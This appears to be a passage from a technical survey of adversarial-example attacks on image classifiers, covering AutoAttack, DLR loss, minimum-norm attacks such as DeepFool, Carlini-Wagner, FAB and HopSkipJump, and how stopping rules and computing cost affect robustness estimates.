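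A targeted attack pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class, t. Putting z_t in the numerator would not be enough, because if t had the third-highest score, the numerator and denominator would be equal and the loss would stay at −1. The targeted version avoids this by changing the denominator too:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (highest score − average of the third- and fourth-highest scores)

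The choice of loss mattered more than the step size in Croce and Hein's comparison. Switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average robust accuracy from 54.00% to 48.53%. A plain margin loss, the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, did almost as well at 49.46%, but on some networks it was much worse than DLR.

Dividing by a difference of scores may weaken an attack on networks where it isn't needed. Gao and colleagues ran a targeted 20-step attack with seven losses on one adversarially trained network, using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The plain difference z_t − z_y succeeded on 5,219 images and targeted DLR on 5,078. DLR succeeded on only two images where the plain difference failed. This is good evidence for the plain difference on a network with well-behaved gradients, but the experiment did not test the badly scaled scores that DLR was meant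 to handle.

### Rounding errors in the gradient

Cross-entropy gradients can be inaccurate well before they reach zero. If we multiply the scores in the example by 10 instead of 100, the stronger rival has a probability of about 10⁻¹³. 32-bit arithmetic can store that number, but it rounds the correct class's probability to exactly 1. The part of the gradient that lowers the correct score then disappears, while the part that raises the rival's score remains.

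Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, derive a bound on such errors. They look at the relative error, which is the error as a fraction of the true value, in the part of the gradient that closes the gap between the two highest scores. Before an untargeted attack has succeeded, the relative error is at most

2⁻²³ / |c (1 − p₁) ∇(z₂ − z₁)|

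for 32-bit numbers. Here z₁ and z₂ are the two highest scores, c is a factor by which the attacker multiplies all the scores, and p₁ is the top class's probability after that multiplication. The bound explodes as p₁ approaches 1. If the gradient term is too small to store at all, the relative error is 1, meaning that the whole term has gone.

The remedy is to set c = t/(z₁ − z₂), recomputing it at each step and treating it as a constant when taking the gradient. An earlier version of the method used t = 1, but Yu and colleagues choose the t that makes the bound smallest. With two classes, the quantity to maximise is t/(1 + eᵗ), which peaks at 0.278 when t is about 1.28. At t = 1 it is already 0.269, so in this simple case nearly all the benefit comes from rescaling the scores rather than from optimising t. Yu and colleagues report stronger attacks than with cross-entropy, margin loss, DLR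 or the earlier version on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also criticise DLR and margin loss for using only a few of the scores, whereas rescaled cross-entropy uses them all.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

No loss or step rule works on every network, so Croce and Hein combined attacks that fail for different reasons. AutoAttack runs four of them, always in the same order:

| Attack | Method | Length |
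|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Raises the loss for the correct class | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Pushes towards each of nine wrong classes | 100 steps per class |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches each of nine wrong classes | 100 steps per class |
| Square Attack | Searches at random, without gradients | Up to 5,000 queries |

The nine target classes are the highest-scoring wrong classes on the original image, which are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10. On 35 of 36 CIFAR and ImageNet networks, targeted Auto-PGD, which aims at one class at a time, gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted DLR version with five random restarts.

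FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, is the only one of AutoAttack's four attacks designed to keep the perturbation small. Square Attack needs only the classifier's scores. It picks a random square patch of the image, changes its pixels, projects the result back into the allowed ball, and keeps the change if the loss improves. The patches get smaller during the search. Square Attack never computes or estimates a gradient, so gradient masking cannot directly affect it.

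AutoAttack counts an image as not robust if any of its four attacks succeeds. The benefit is clearest against a defence called k-winners-take-all, which makes gradients unreliable by making the classifier's scores jump abruptly as the image changes. One such network had an accuracy of 79.28% on unperturbed images, and FAB did not lower it at all. Auto-PGD lowered it to 39.99% with cross-entropy and 32.34% with targeted DLR, and Square Attack lowered it to 20.44%. The four together lowered it to 18.50%, further than any one alone, because Auto-PGD succeeded on some images where Square Attack failed.

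That figure was still far too high. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, the accuracy on 500 test images fell to 8.0%. AutoAttack's limits on steps and queries are a compromise between attack strength and computing time.

### Stopping between attacks and stopping within one

AutoAttack stops between attacks, leaving an image out of the later attacks once an earlier one has made the network misclassify it. This cannot change the robust accuracy, and it saves most of the computation on weak networks. An image misclassified under the first attack needs 100 gradient steps, while one that withstands every attack needs 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries, so AutoAttack takes longest on the most robust networks.

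Stopping within an attack would mean ending Auto-PGD's 100 steps at the first misclassified iterate, but the published algorithm always completes all its steps. Melis, Scionis and colleagues report query counts in *Less is More?* that fit this description. They ran AutoAttack in stages on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and counted every network evaluation and every gradient computation as a query. The table gives their results for a robust network and, in the last column, for a network with the k-winners-take-all defence.

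| Attacks run so far | Success rate, robust network | Queries per image, robust network | Success rate, k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% |
| + targeted Auto-PGD | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% |
| + targeted FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% |

One hundred steps of Auto-PGD take about 200 queries. Runs on the robust network averaged 196 queries despite a success rate of 28.6%, so they probably continued after the first success. Stopping there should have made the average well below 196. The last row shows the effect of leaving out images that were already fooled. Square Attack added 3,393 queries per image when averaged over all images, or almost exactly 5,000 for each of the 67.8% that were left.

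Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two Auto-PGD attacks on ordinary robust networks and saving the full suite for cases where evaluators suspect gradient masking. On the robust network above, FAB and Square Attack more than quadrupled the running time and found nothing new, and two other robust networks gave similar results. But it is difficult to know when to suspect masking, since evaluators often run Square Attack to check for it. On the k-winners-take-all network, stopping after the two Auto-PGD attacks would have missed more than ten percentage points of successes.

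Continuing past the first misclassification does affect robust accuracy in one setting, when the defence adds randomness. The classifier may then give the same image different labels on different runs, so a perturbation that has only just crossed the boundary may work on one run and fail on the next. Croce and Hein therefore leave FAB out when they test such defences, because it returns images on or very near the boundary. They keep the cross-entropy attack, which keeps lowering the confidence in the correct class after the label has changed and was the strongest of their attacks on these defences.

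### Getting a distance out of AutoAttack

AutoAttack normally reports robust accuracy at one ε. The perturbations it finds mostly have norms close to ε, because Auto-PGD produces most of them. FAB minimises the norm and could give tighter bounds for those images, but it runs only on the images that both versions of Auto-PGD failed to break. These are most likely the ones farthest from the decision boundary.

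An evaluator can still estimate distances by repeating the suite at many budgets, but this takes many hours. On one graphics card, Gao and colleagues needed 5,970 seconds, about 100 minutes, to run AutoAttack with its targeted attacks on a small CIFAR-10 network. At the same speed, testing every budget from 1/255 to 16/255 would take about 26 hours. A binary search would take about eight hours, with one run at 16/255 and four more to narrow the interval to a single level. The real times would differ, since small budgets leave more images for the slow later attacks. Working upwards from the smallest budget lets the evaluator drop each image once an attack succeeds on it. Twenty-step PGD took 60 seconds on the same network, so 16 budgets would take 16 minutes, but with a greater risk of missing adversarial examples.

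### Software libraries

Users cannot tell an attack's stopping rule from its name in a software library. The documentation of torchattacks, an open-source PyTorch library, lists PGD, Auto-PGD, DeepFool, FAB, Square Attack and AutoAttack together, although some use up a perturbation budget and others minimise a norm. Its Auto-PGD function returns only the perturbed images, so the user has to run them through the classifier again to see which ones succeeded, and measure the perturbations separately. Siedel and colleagues found that the PGD attacks in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox continue after the label changes. Anyone who calculates distances from a library's output should first check whether the attack stops when it succeeds, and whether it returns the last iterate, the one with the highest loss or the one with the smallest perturbation.

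### Cheaper alternatives

Two attacks from 2022 are designed to match AutoAttack's robust accuracy in a fraction of the time. The Minimum-Margin attack of Gao and colleagues uses the plain difference z_t − z_y as its loss and Auto-PGD's rule for halving the step size. It targets the wrong classes one at a time, from most to least probable on the original image, and stops when one succeeds or it has tried a set number of classes. It checks for success only after completing all the steps for a class, so it too can stop only between attacks.

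The fast version tries three classes for 20 steps each, and the thorough version tries nine for 100 steps each. These are the results at a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 time | SVHN accuracy | SVHN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.14% | 60 s | 57.68% | 166 s |
| Minimum-Margin, fast | 46.69% | 126 s | 49.15% | 332 s |
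| Minimum-Margin, thorough | 46.11% | 1,421 s | 47.29% | 4,431 s |
| AutoAttack | 46.12% | 5,970 s | 47.36% | 25,116 s |

Gao and colleagues claim performance comparable to AutoAttack's in 3% of the computing time. That figure is for the fast version, compared with a variant of AutoAttack without the targeted attacks. Compared with the standard suite, the fast version takes 2% of the time on CIFAR-10, but its estimate is 0.6 points too high there and 1.8 points too high on SVHN. The thorough version is the better substitute because it matches AutoAttack in about a quarter of the time or less.

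Both versions depend on gradients, so a defence like k-winners-take-all could well defeat them. They also choose classes by rank, the weakness Melamed and colleagues found in AutoAttack on ImageNet. This did little harm on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, because trying three classes achieved 99.49% of the success of trying all of them.

*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that saves time by choosing better starting points and skipping hard images. Before each run, the attack takes a few large steps that push the classifier's scores in some direction, then starts PGD from there. The directions are random in the first round, and later rounds favour directions similar to those that succeeded. At the start of each round, the attack also ranks the remaining images by margin loss, sets aside those furthest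 from misclassification, and gives the rest more steps. The share set aside starts at zero, rises by ten percentage points each round to 90%, then rises more slowly to 97%.

On each of 47 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 defences, Adaptive Auto Attack gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, by 0.1 points on average. It needed 10.4 times fewer evaluations of the network and 5.4 times fewer gradient computations. These reductions were smaller on some of the defences where ordinary PGD overestimates robustness most. On one of these defences, accuracy was 54.63% under PGD and 36.31% under Adaptive Auto Attack, which needed only 2.7 times fewer evaluations and 1.5 times fewer gradient computations than AutoAttack.

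Setting hard images aside is safe when measuring robust accuracy, because they count as robust, but it leaves their distances without any bound. Adaptive Auto Attack stops a run at the first misclassified iterate and returns it, which saves computation but doesn't make the perturbation small. The attack starts from a random point in the ball and takes steps of length ε, so the perturbation has usually reached size ε by the first success.

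## Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation

A minimum-norm attack has no fixed budget. It has to change the classifier's answer while keeping the perturbation small, and many steps that help with one aim hurt the other. The attacks differ most in what they do after the classifier first gets the image wrong. DeepFool stops there, but most later attacks continue, because the first misclassified image gives them an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that they can then lower.

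The two-pixel linear classifier from earlier illustrates the differences. Its weights are 3 and 4, its score on the original input is 0.5, and its answer is correct as long as the score is positive. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the answer lowers the pixels by 0.06 and 0.08, a length of 0.1.

### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treat the network as if it were linear, solve that easy problem exactly, and repeat from the new point. Suppose there are two classes and a score f whose sign decides between them. From the iterate xₜ, the step is

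rₜ = −f(xₜ) ∇f(xₜ) / ‖∇f(xₜ)‖₂²

This is the shortest ℓ2 step that brings the linear approximation of f to zero. In the two-pixel example, the step is −0.5 × (3, 4)/25 = (−0.06, −0.08), which gives the exact answer in one step.

With more than two classes, DeepFool divides the score gap to each other class by the norm of the gradient difference, as in the formula for multi-class linear classifiers, and steps to the boundary with the smallest ratio. It recomputes the ratios at every iterate, so the class it moves towards can change. The same method works for other norms if the ratio uses the dual norm of the gradient difference and the step direction changes accordingly.

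DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes. Its steps often converge to a point on the boundary, where the two classes score equally, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total perturbation by 1 + η, with η = 0.02. In the example, this gives a perturbation of 0.102.

For two classes, DeepFool is a version of Newton's method for finding a zero of a function, which can jump well past the zero if the function gets steeper. Suppose that changing one pixel by t gives a score of 0.5 − 2t − 10t². The slope at t = 0 is −2, so the first step is 0.5/2 = 0.25. The score there is −0.625, so the attack stops, although the score already reached zero at t = 0.145. With the extra 2%, DeepFool returns 0.255, which is 76% too large. If the score levels off instead, each step falls short, and DeepFool approaches the boundary from the side where the input is still classified correctly.

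Even if each step is the shortest possible, their sum also may not be the shortest route from the original image. Croce and Hein point out that nothing in DeepFool's update pulls the iterate back towards the original. They also criticise DeepFool for ignoring pixel limits when it computes each step and clipping the result afterwards. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

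"DeepFool: a simple and accurate method to fool deep neural networks" shows that a loose estimate of the smallest perturbation can also mislead about how robustness changes. In its experiment, a CIFAR-10 network was trained further on images from the fast gradient sign method, and its robustness was measured after each pass through the data. Measurements with the fast gradient sign method exaggerated the effect of this training and missed a loss of robustness after the first pass that DeepFool detected.

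DeepFool takes little compute because it usually needs fewer than three steps. Each step needs a gradient for every class it considers, so implementations let the user limit the number of classes. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists this setting and notes that DeepFool cannot target a chosen class.

DeepFool can fail completely if it takes gradients of the class probabilities instead of the scores. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found this on networks trained with defensive distillation, which makes the scores so large that the gradients of the probabilities round to zero. The same thing happened to the cross-entropy gradient in the earlier example with scores multiplied by 100. DeepFool avoids this problem if it uses gradients of the scores.

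### Carlini and Wagner's weighted objective

The attack of Carlini and Wagner replaces the hard condition "the classifier must be wrong" with a penalty. For a target class t, its ℓ2 version minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max( highest score of any class other than t − score of t, 0 )

The penalty falls to zero when t reaches the highest score. The weight c sets how much the penalty counts compared with the size of the perturbation.

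In the two-pixel example, a perturbation of length r in the best direction lowers the score to 0.5 − 5r, which reaches zero at the boundary, r = 0.1. The attack therefore minimises r² + c(0.5 − 5r) up to the boundary and r² beyond it. If c is below 0.04, the minimum is at r = 2.5c, short of the boundary, and the attack fails. If c is 0.04 or more, the minimum is on the boundary.

An attacker does not know the right weight in advance, so the attack searches for it. In *l2_attack.py*, a published version of the attack's code (Carlini, 2016), the search starts at c = 0.001 and multiplies c by 10 until the attack succeeds. It then bisects between the largest weight that failed and the smallest that succeeded. In the example, the attack fails at 0.001 and 0.01 and succeeds at 0.1. The search then tries 0.055, which succeeds, 0.0325, which fails, and 0.04375, which succeeds.

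A very large weight can give a larger perturbation than a smaller weight would. Every weight above 0.04 has the same exact minimum in the example, but gradient descent on a real network does not find the exact minimum. With a large weight, its first steps follow the direction that reduces the penalty fastest and almost ignore the norm. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with weights below 0.1 and always succeeded with weights above 1, but with larger perturbations. The smallest successful weight gave a perturbation within 5% of the one from the best weight in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

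The form of the penalty also affects the size of the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties and found that the worst produced perturbations three times as large as the best. Cross-entropy, the usual choice at the time, was the worst. Its gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image but about 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A weight large enough to move the image was therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large near the boundary, where the balance between norm and penalty matters most. The difference in scores has a much steadier gradient, so one weight can work for the whole run.

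The attack keeps every pixel valid by writing each pixel of the perturbed image as ½(tanh w + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1. It then adjusts w instead of δ, using Adam, a standard optimiser. To reduce the risk of a poor local minimum, Carlini and Wagner also start from several random points, each no further from the original image than the closest adversarial example found so far. At the end, they round each pixel to an 8-bit level and, if this weakens the attack, repair the attack by changing one pixel at a time.

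Once the target class wins, the penalty and its gradient are zero. Only the norm remains, so the next steps move the image back towards the original until the classifier is right again and the penalty returns. The iterates therefore tend to stay near the boundary. Carlini's code checks every iterate at every weight and keeps the successful one with the smallest ℓ2 norm.

With the code's default settings, the attack tries nine weights for 10,000 steps each, which takes a lot of computation. Carlini and Wagner report that their ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks are typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones. They also found that Adam came within 95% of the optimum in the first 1,000 steps in 92% of cases, so most of a full run goes into small improvements and the remaining hard cases.

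### Early abort and the confidence margin

When the ABORT_EARLY option in Carlini's ℓ2 code is on, the code checks the loss ten times during each run of gradient descent. If the loss has not fallen by at least 0.01% since the last check, the code ends that run and moves on to the next weight. The option does not stop the attack at the first misclassification, so the classifier may have been wrong for thousands of steps when a run ends. The code sums the loss over all images in a batch, so the number of steps an image gets depends on the other images processed with it.

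In Carlini (2016), an option with the same name in *l0_attack.py* has a different effect. It ends gradient descent at the first valid solution, and it is on by default. The ℓ0 attack uses each solution to find the pixels that contribute least to the misclassification, restores their original values, freezes them and searches again with the rest. It therefore continues to reduce the number of changed pixels after the first success. When a search fails, the attack returns the last set of changes that worked. Stopping each search early saves time, but the pixel ranking may be less accurate than one based on a fully optimised solution.

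Carlini and Wagner's ℓ∞ attack penalises every pixel change above a threshold τ. When all changes are below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and repeats, until it can no longer get every change below the threshold. Putting the ℓ∞ norm itself in the objective works poorly because the norm depends only on the largest change. Gradient descent reduces that change, lets another become the largest, and alternates between the two.

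Other software uses different rules under the same attack name. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner* has a "fast" setting, on by default, that returns the first adversarial example found. Users have to turn it off to get smaller perturbations. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a version that replaces Adam with gradient descent and a search over the step size. Two papers that report "Carlini and Wagner" distances may therefore have used quite different procedures.

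The confidence margin κ can also make the measured distance too large. It replaces the zero in the penalty with −κ, so the attack keeps changing the image until the target's score exceeds every other score by κ. In the two-pixel example, κ = 1 requires a score of −1, which takes a perturbation of at least 1.5/5 = 0.3, three times the true distance. Carlini's ℓ2 code also applies the margin when deciding whether an attack succeeded, so it discards any closer misclassified image that falls short of the margin. A positive κ is useful to an attacker who wants a confident wrong answer, but κ should be zero for measuring distance, as it was in Carlini and Wagner's comparisons.

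### The elastic-net attack

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, adapt the Carlini and Wagner attack to the ℓ1 norm by adding another term to the objective, where f is the same score penalty:

c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

With β = 0 this is the original attack. The ℓ1 term has a sharp corner wherever a pixel is unchanged, so ordinary gradient descent works poorly on it. When Chen and colleagues kept the tanh substitution, changing β had little effect on the adversarial examples. They therefore take a gradient step on the other two terms and then shrink each pixel's total change by β, setting any change smaller than β to zero, which keeps the perturbation sparse. Suppose β is 0.01 and a pixel starts at 0.50. If the gradient step takes it to 0.53, the shrinkage brings it to 0.52. If the step takes it only to 0.494, it returns to 0.50.

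The attack runs all its iterations and then chooses one of the successful images. Chen and colleagues choose the image whose perturbation has either the smallest ℓ1 norm or the smallest combined penalty, β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂². The two rules can select different images from the same run, and the ℓ1 rule is the right one for measuring an ℓ1 distance. Because it searches over c, the attack takes about as much computation as Carlini and Wagner's, and the user also has to choose β.

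### Shrinking and enlarging the radius

*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) presents a faster ℓ2 attack, DDN, because Carlini and Wagner's needs too many iterations to be practical for training robust networks. DDN has no weight to search for. At each step, the gradient changes the direction of the perturbation, and a separate rule sets its length to a radius ε:

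εₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ) εₜ if the classifier is wrong at xₜ
εₜ₊₁ = (1 + γ) εₜ if it is right

γ is usually 0.05. The attack searches a slightly smaller ball after each success and a slightly larger one after each failure. It returns the smallest successful perturbation.

The Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) attack extends this idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Until it first succeeds, it sets the radius using a linear estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. After that, it shrinks and enlarges the radius as DDN does, but it decreases γ during the run and, after a success, never sets the radius larger than the smallest perturbation found so far. FMN projects the perturbation into the ball, so it may be shorter than the radius, whereas DDN always rescales it to the full radius before clipping the pixels.

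The table shows four steps of both rules on the two-pixel example, where the true distance is 0.1. Both attacks start with a successful perturbation of size 0.12 that already points in the best direction and reaches the boundary of the ball. To make the changes easy to see, γ is 20% at every step for DDN, and 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5% at successive steps for FMN.

| Step | DDN radius | Classifier | FMN radius | Classifier |
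|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1200 | wrong | 0.1200 | wrong |
| 1 | 0.0960 | right | 0.0960 | right |
| 2 | 0.1152 | wrong | 0.1056 | wrong |
| 3 | 0.0922 | right | 0.1003 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.1106 | wrong | 0.0978 | right |

DDN's best bound after four steps is 0.1106 and FMN's is 0.1003. An attack that stopped at the first success would have returned 0.12.

A constant γ is less crude than the table suggests. With γ = 0.05, one shrinkage and one enlargement multiply the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so each pair reduces it by a quarter of a percent. Successful steps eventually land within about that margin of the boundary in the current direction. The starting radius can slow the search more. DDN normally starts at a radius of 1. If the true distance is 0.1 and every step succeeds, the radius takes 45 steps to fall below it.

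Each step of both attacks needs one forward pass to compute the scores and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The attacks fail when the gradient gives a poor direction, because changing the radius does not by itself correct the direction. FMN reduces the score gap between the correct class and its strongest rival, so in the earlier example with rivals A and B, it would change only the first pixel and settle around A's boundary at 0.2, although B's boundary is at 0.1. If the gradient is zero, both attacks may find no successful perturbation.

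### FAB and the pull towards the original

FAB uses the same linear approximation as DeepFool. At each iterate, it finds the nearest rival class and replaces the boundary with a flat one, the hyperplane where the linear approximations of the two scores are equal. DeepFool would move the iterate straight to this hyperplane. FAB also projects the original image onto it and mixes the two results:

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − α) · (projection of xₜ) + α · (projection of x)

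α = min( dₜ / (dₜ + d₀), α_max )

Here dₜ and d₀ are the distances of the iterate and the original image from the hyperplane. Both projections respect the pixel limits, so the attack does not need DeepFool's crude clipping to correct them. The flat boundary is accurate only near the iterate, so α is small when the iterate is close to the boundary and the original is far from it. Croce and Hein also cap α at 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. (The formula leaves out a small extension of both projections, 5% on these datasets, which helps the iterate to cross the boundary.)

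After a success, FAB stores the image if it is the closest so far, shortens its perturbation to 90% of its length, and continues from there. In the two-pixel example, suppose a run has lowered the first pixel by 0.14 and left the second unchanged. The score is 0.08, so the classifier is still right. DeepFool would step to the boundary and stop with changes of 0.1496 and 0.0128, a perturbation of length 0.150 before it adds its extra 2%. Bisection could not shorten this perturbation, because the perturbed image is already on the boundary.

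FAB's projection of the original image has changes of 0.06 and 0.08, and α is 0.1. The mixture has changes of about 0.1406 and 0.0195 and a length of 0.142. It also lies on the boundary, but closer to the original. If we ignore the extension and count a tie as a success, FAB then shortens the perturbation by a tenth and projects again. The first of these cycles reduces the length to 0.130. By the tenth, FAB has moved along the boundary until the length is 0.1009, within 1% of the true distance.

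Croce and Hein tested these additions on an MNIST network trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The pull towards the original improved on DeepFool even without the move back after a success, and it also helped when that move was included. Random restarts, which begin half as far from the original as the closest adversarial example found so far, improved results further.

Each FAB iteration needs two forward passes and a backward step that computes the gradients of all the class scores. The backward step takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, so Croce and Hein also offer a version that targets one class at a time and needs only the gradient of one score difference. With 100 iterations and three evaluations for the final search, this version takes 303 passes per class, or 2,727 for nine classes. Melis and colleagues measured nearly the same number on the robust network described earlier,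 where FAB took about 2,729 queries for each image that the previous attacks had failed to break.

A single run gives estimates of robust accuracy at every budget. Croce and Hein note that if an evaluator only wants robust accuracy at a few fixed budgets, FAB can stop once it finds an adversarial example within the smallest one. Finding a smaller perturbation after that would not change the result at any of those budgets.

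FAB uses score differences, so the scale of the scores does not affect it. It fails when the gradients point the wrong way, as on the k-winners-take-all network. Its settings are also not quite universal, since Croce and Hein extended the projections by 30% instead of 5% and halved the cap on α for a reduced version of ImageNet.

### Starting from a misclassified image

An attack can also start from an image on the wrong side of the decision boundary and move towards the original. The starting image may be random noise or a photograph of another class, as long as the classifier does not give it the original's correct label. Stopping at the first success would be pointless, because the starting image already counts as a success and is usually very far from the original. However, its distance from the original gives the attack a valid upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation from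 the beginning.

The Boundary Attack is the simplest of these. At each step it makes a small random move that keeps the distance to the original roughly constant, then a small move towards the original. If the classifier is still wrong, the attack keeps the new point. Otherwise, it tries again from the old one. It adjusts the size of its moves depending on how often they succeed. The attack uses only the predicted label, so it works on a model whose scores and gradients are hidden, and gradient masking does not affect it directly. But most random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly useless, so it often needs tens or hundreds of thousands of queries.

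HopSkipJump also uses only labels, but it estimates a useful direction from them. Each iteration has three parts:

1. Bisect between the current misclassified image and the original to reach the boundary.
2. Add many small random perturbations u to the boundary point and check each label. Average the u's, counting those that give a wrong label as positive and those that give the right label as negative. The average points roughly at right angles to the boundary, into the misclassified region.
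3. Take a step in that direction, shortening it if the classifier would be right, and return to the bisection.

The step away from the original brings the next boundary crossing closer to it. In the two-pixel example, DeepFool stopped at a boundary point with pixel changes of 0.1496 and 0.0128. A step of 0.05 at right angles to the boundary makes the changes 0.1796 and 0.0528 and increases the perturbation's length from 0.150 to 0.187. But the straight line from this point back to the original crosses the boundary where the length is 0.125.

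Nearly all the queries go into estimating the direction. *PopSkipJump* (2021), which adapts HopSkipJump to classifiers that give random answers, reports that even its more demanding bisection needs only about a hundredth as many queries as the direction estimates. HopSkipJump normally uses 100 random perturbations in the first iteration, and the number grows with the square root of the iteration, so ten iterations take about 2,250 queries for the directions alone. With too few perturbations, the estimated direction is mostly noise.

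A 2019 attack, usually called the Brendel–Bethge attack after its inventors, starts like the Boundary Attack but uses gradients instead of random samples to find the direction. It approximates the boundary near the current point using the gradient of the score difference, then solves a small optimisation problem to find the step that ends closest to the original image. The step must be no longer than a set radius, end on the approximate boundary and respect the pixel limits. The attack can measure ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distances by changing the norm in this problem.

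In the two-pixel example with a step limit of 0.05, the Brendel–Bethge attack would move along the boundary from 0.150 to 0.118, then 0.101, then 0.1. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, plus the time to solve the small optimization problem. The attack uses gradients only near the boundary, where the competing scores are close together, so a gradient that vanishes around the original image doesn't necessarily stop it. But it still fails where the gradient at the boundary is misleading. It can also stop at a point that is closest to the original image only within its part of the boundary, so running it from several different starting images may find a smaller perturbation than one long run.

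### APGDmin

Scionis and colleagues regard Auto-PGD as one of the best attacks for ℓ1 and ℓ∞, but it works at a fixed budget. They therefore turn it into a minimum-norm attack, APGDmin, which keeps Auto-PGD's projected gradient steps but gives each image its own radius and changes that radius during the run.

APGDmin sets its first radius from a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, using the dual norm of the gradient. It then adjusts the radius as FMN does, shrinking it towards the smallest successful perturbation after a success and enlarging it after a failure, with smaller changes as the run goes on. The step size changes in proportion to the radius, so if the radius falls from 0.10 to 0.08, the step also shrinks by a fifth.

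APGDmin also changes where Auto-PGD resumes after halving the step size at a checkpoint. It continues from the best adversarial example so far instead of the iterate with the highest loss, so the search doesn't return to a point far from the original just because the model misclassifies it with high confidence.

For ℓ1, the attack needs three changes besides a different radius. It modifies only some of the pixels at each step, drops the momentum term, and projects exactly onto the set of images that satisfy both the radius and the pixel limits. These changes come from an existing ℓ1 version of Auto-PGD.

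Scionis and colleagues run APGDmin for 500 steps, or 1,000 queries if each forward or backward pass counts as one. With the same number of queries, ordinary 100-step Auto-PGD could test only five perturbation budgets. A single APGDmin run can still miss the nearest boundary, so they also use random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong classes, with both cross-entropy and DLR as losses. When they divided 12,000 queries among several ℓ1 attacks to get the tightest robustness curve, they gave APGDmin 9,000, mostly for restarts.

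The table shows how much computation one run of each main attack design takes. The run lengths are common settings or examples from above, not the lengths each attack needs to reach a given accuracy.

| Attack | Passes per step | Length of run | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, ten classes | 1 forward, 10 backward | 2 steps | about 22 |
| Carlini and Wagner, ℓ2 | 1 forward, 1 backward | 9 weights, 10,000 steps each | 180,000 |
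| DDN or FMN | 1 forward, 1 backward | 500 steps | 1,000 |
| FAB, one target class | 2 forward, 1 backward | 100 steps and final search | 303 |
| Boundary Attack | at least 1 forward | 25,000 steps | at least 25,000 |
| HopSkipJump | 100 forward or more | 10 iterations | about 2,250, plus bisection |
| Brendel–Bethge | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1,000 steps | 2,000, plus finding a start |
| APGDmin | 1 forward, 1 backward | 500 steps | 1,000 |

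## Experiments on stopping early and on continuing

### PGD that stops when the label changes

Siedel and colleagues tested first-success stopping on three CIFAR-10 networks of the same or similar design. The "standard" network had ordinary training. The "robust" network also trained on randomly altered images, such as blends of two photographs and images with added noise, but not on adversarial examples. The third network, from Ding and colleagues, was trained using adversarial examples.

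The attack takes up to 500 PGD steps and sets no other limit on the perturbation. The step size is 0.0003 for ℓ∞, 0.005 for ℓ2 and 0.2 for ℓ1. In ℓ2, 500 steps can cover a distance of at most 2.5. This was too short for some images on the adversarially trained network, so Siedel and colleagues allowed 10,000 steps there.

They chose the step size after small trials on 50 and 20 images, in which smaller steps reduced the mean distance but increased the computing time. Small steps matter here because the standard network's mean ℓ∞ distance is only 0.0052, or 1.3 brightness levels. A step of one level would be three quarters of that distance, while a step of 0.0003 is about 6% of it. The attack is still quick, since 17 or 18 steps of 0.0003 cover the mean distance.

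### Comparison with other attacks

Siedel and colleagues then compared this attack with others from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, using 20 images and the standard network. The best attack depended on the norm:

- In ℓ∞, PGD with early stopping found the smallest perturbations on average. HopSkipJump did better on some images but took longer per step. Carlini and Wagner's attack also gave good results, while DeepFool and the elastic-net attack often returned large perturbations.
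- In ℓ2, Carlini and Wagner's attack tended to find the smallest perturbations, but it took about 40 times as long as PGD. PGD did better on some images.
- In ℓ1, the elastic-net attack beat PGD on nearly every image, although it was slower.

Some of these results reflect what each attack minimises. DeepFool in its usual form looks for a small ℓ2 norm and the elastic-net attack for a small ℓ1 norm, so neither directly minimises the largest pixel change. DeepFool also stops at the first success, so the stopping rule cannot explain why PGD did better. Step size may explain part of the difference, because DeepFool steps straight to its estimate of the boundary, while this version of PGD approaches the boundary in small steps.

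The slower attacks also had short runs. Siedel and colleagues gave Carlini and Wagner's attack 40 iterations, whereas Carlini's code allows 10,000 for each weight. A longer run might have found smaller perturbations, but it would have taken even longer. The comparison is good evidence that PGD with small steps is a fast baseline, but with only 20 images and one network, it is weak evidence for any finer ranking of the attacks.

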